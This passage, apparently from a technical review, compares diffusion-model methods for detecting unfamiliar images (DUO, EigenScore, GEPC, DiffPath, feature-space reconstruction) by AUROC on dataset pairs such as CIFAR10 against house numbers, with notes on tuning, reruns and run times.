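| Average | 70.4 | 85.6 | 89.7 | 83.8 | 81.7 |

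Sensitivity works well on the pairs where reconstruction does worst. With CIFAR10 as the familiar images and house numbers as the unfamiliar ones, using sensitivity raises the score from 14.8 to 98.6. Reconstruction helps when the familiar images are house numbers, where sensitivity alone scores 90 or less. With 500 images in each group, differences of a point or two near the middle of the scale mean little.

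DUO remains weak when the familiar data are varied. On CIFAR-100 against faces it scores 54.4, barely better than guessing, although reconstruction alone scores 69.7. Because of the rotated copies, DUO gave reconstruction a weight of only 0.32. Equal weights would have raised its score to 61.4. EigenScore scores 42.7 on the same pair, worse than guessing, so uncertainty can also rank images the wrong way round.

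On larger images, DUO's lead was wider. Using a model of human faces at 256 by 256 pixels, it distinguished them from animal faces and microscope images with an AUROC of 99.9, while the next best detector, GEPC, averaged 82.6. When the familiar data came from ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs, at 64 by 64 pixels, DUO scored 95.2 on house numbers and 81.3 on textures, while the detector with many noise levels scored 20.8 and 57.0. That detector had overcome the inversion on small photographs with the help of LPIPS, but its score on house numbers shows that its default settings do not prevent inversion on every dataset.

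### Published figures and reruns

The ranking of the other detectors depends partly on who ran them and with which model. Rouzoumka and colleagues report figures for nine of the 12 pairs, leaving out those with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data. The earlier figures in the table come from their comparison, except EigenScore's, which is an average of its own published results on the same nine pairs. Run times are for one image on an A100 graphics processor.

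| Detector | 12 pairs, Javid and colleagues | Nine pairs, Javid and colleagues | Nine pairs, earlier figures | Evaluations | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUO | 89.7 | 96.9 | – | 197 | 0.28 |
| EigenScore | 83.8 | 92.5 | 93.0 | 7,000 | 9.48 |
| Many noise levels | 81.7 | 88.6 | 74.2 | 350 | 3.62 |
| GEPC | 78.4 | 85.6 | 90.8 | 16 | 0.15 |
| DiffPath | 78.4 | 81.3 | 91.8 | 10 | 0.29 |
| SCOPED | 75.6 | 80.3 | 89.2 | – | – |

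GEPC, DiffPath and SCOPED all score 5 to 11 points lower in the newer comparison. Much of DiffPath's drop comes from one pair, house numbers against faces, where its AUROC fell from 97.9 to 32.8. The two comparisons ran DiffPath with different models, both trained on faces, so whether DiffPath works can depend on the choice of model.

In the comparison by Rouzoumka and colleagues, every diffusion detector uses the same model, trained on faces, for all nine pairs. This severely disadvantaged the detector with many noise levels, which is designed for a model trained on the familiar data. It scored only 39.0 on CIFAR10 against house numbers. DUO had a separate model for each familiar dataset, so its 96.9 and DiffPath's 91.8 were not obtained under equal conditions either. Javid and colleagues leave using a single general model for DUO to future work.

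EigenScore averaged 86.9 over all 12 pairs in its own paper, compared with 83.8 in the newer comparison by Javid and colleagues. Shoushtari and colleagues had chosen its noise levels separately for each pair, using validation images that included 500 unfamiliar ones, so the higher average shows how well the method can work when someone already knows what the unfamiliar images look like. With fixed noise levels it averaged 83.4, close to Javid and colleagues' result. Most of the difference between the tuned and fixed averages comes from CIFAR-100 against faces, where EigenScore scored 70.0 with tuned noise levels of 450 and 500, but 44.8 with the fixed levels from 100 to 300.

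The 81.7 for many noise levels and the results on all 12 pairs match, to the last digit, those that Shoushtari and colleagues published. The two papers share an author and a testing protocol, so the newer one probably reuses the older results rather than independently confirming them.

DUO uses far fewer evaluations than EigenScore, and its evaluations are independent, so a GPU can run many at once. DUO therefore takes about as long as DiffPath, whose ten evaluations must run in order. GEPC is about twice as fast as either.

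### Scores based on probability

A diffusion model can also estimate how probable an image is by adding up the errors in its predicted noise over all noise levels. Lower errors mean a higher probability. Each error is the one-step reconstruction error multiplied by a_t/s_t, so the estimate is a weighted combination of reconstruction errors and has the same weakness. In the tests by Shoushtari and colleagues, the estimate had an average AUROC of 58.4 over the 12 pairs, and 57.6 after correction for the size of the compressed image.

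In *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, Goodier and Campbell (2023) try to remove the effect of visual complexity by comparing one model's errors at different noise levels. At low noise, the prediction error depends strongly on how simple the image is, because noise is easy to recognise on a smooth background. At higher noise, it depends more on whether the model was trained on this kind of image. Their score is the average error over the low noise levels minus the average over all levels, and a low score marks an image as unfamiliar.

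Suppose a familiar shirt has an average error of 0.60 at low noise and 0.40 over all noise levels, while an unfamiliar digit has errors of 0.30 and 0.35. The digit's lower overall error makes it look more familiar than the shirt. But subtracting the overall error from the low-noise error gives a score of 0.20 for the shirt and −0.05 for the digit, and the digit's lower score makes it look less familiar.

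For a model trained on clothes (Fashion-MNIST) and tested on MNIST digits, the overall error gave an AUROC of 78.4, while the new score gave between 98.5 and 100. The boundary between low noise and the rest could lie anywhere from a twentieth to a half of the full range with little effect, which is useful for someone who cannot tune it.

The evidence from colour photographs is less clear. On CIFAR10 against house numbers, Goodier and Campbell report 94.1 for the overall error and 94.7 to 96.4 for the new score. But the house numbers had lower average errors than the photographs at every noise level. If a high error meant an unfamiliar image, the overall error should have scored below 50. The 94.1 may therefore come from treating low errors as the sign of an unfamiliar image, which a user could not have known to do. They tested only two pairs of datasets.

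### Reconstructing features instead of pixels

Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-based Layer-wise Semantic Reconstruction for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*, change what the model has to reconstruct. LPIPS compares features after a model has rebuilt the pixels, whereas their diffusion model never handles pixels at all. It works on features from a vision network trained on ImageNet:

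1. Pass the image through the vision network and collect the features from five stages, from simple edges to whole objects.
2. Average each feature over all positions in the image, which leaves 720 numbers.
3. Add noise to these numbers and reconstruct them with a small diffusion model trained on the features of familiar images.
4. Compare the original and reconstructed features at each stage by the angle between them, and average the results.

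Much of the fine detail that makes a photo hard to denoise disappears in the first two steps. With CIFAR10 as the familiar data, the feature detector averaged an AUROC of 99.7 over seven unfamiliar datasets, or 98.8 with MSE as the error measure. In the same study, the pixel detector with many noise levels scored 78.2. Features alone do not explain the gain, because an autoencoder that reconstructed the same features averaged only 81.2. The feature detector processed about 1,000 images per second, compared with 11 for the pixel detector.

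The decomposition of the error gap applies to any list of numbers, including these features, so unfamiliar features could still be easier to denoise. The choice of distance also still matters. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, detection scores over six unfamiliar datasets averaged 86.4 with MSE and 97.2 with the angle between features. The main comparisons do not include CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the kind of pair on which the pixel detectors performed worst.

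The user must also choose the noise level. The model has 100 levels, and detection was poor at level 1, best from about level 3 to level 10, and worse again above that. Yang and colleagues found this range by testing on six unfamiliar datasets. They also point out that the method depends on the quality of the vision network. Training on ImageNet exposes that network to many kinds of photograph beyond the familiar data, which helps when the unfamiliar inputs are ordinary photographs. For data unlike ImageNet, such as brain scans or records of particle collisions, the user would first have to find a network whose features distinguish familiar from unfamiliar inputs.
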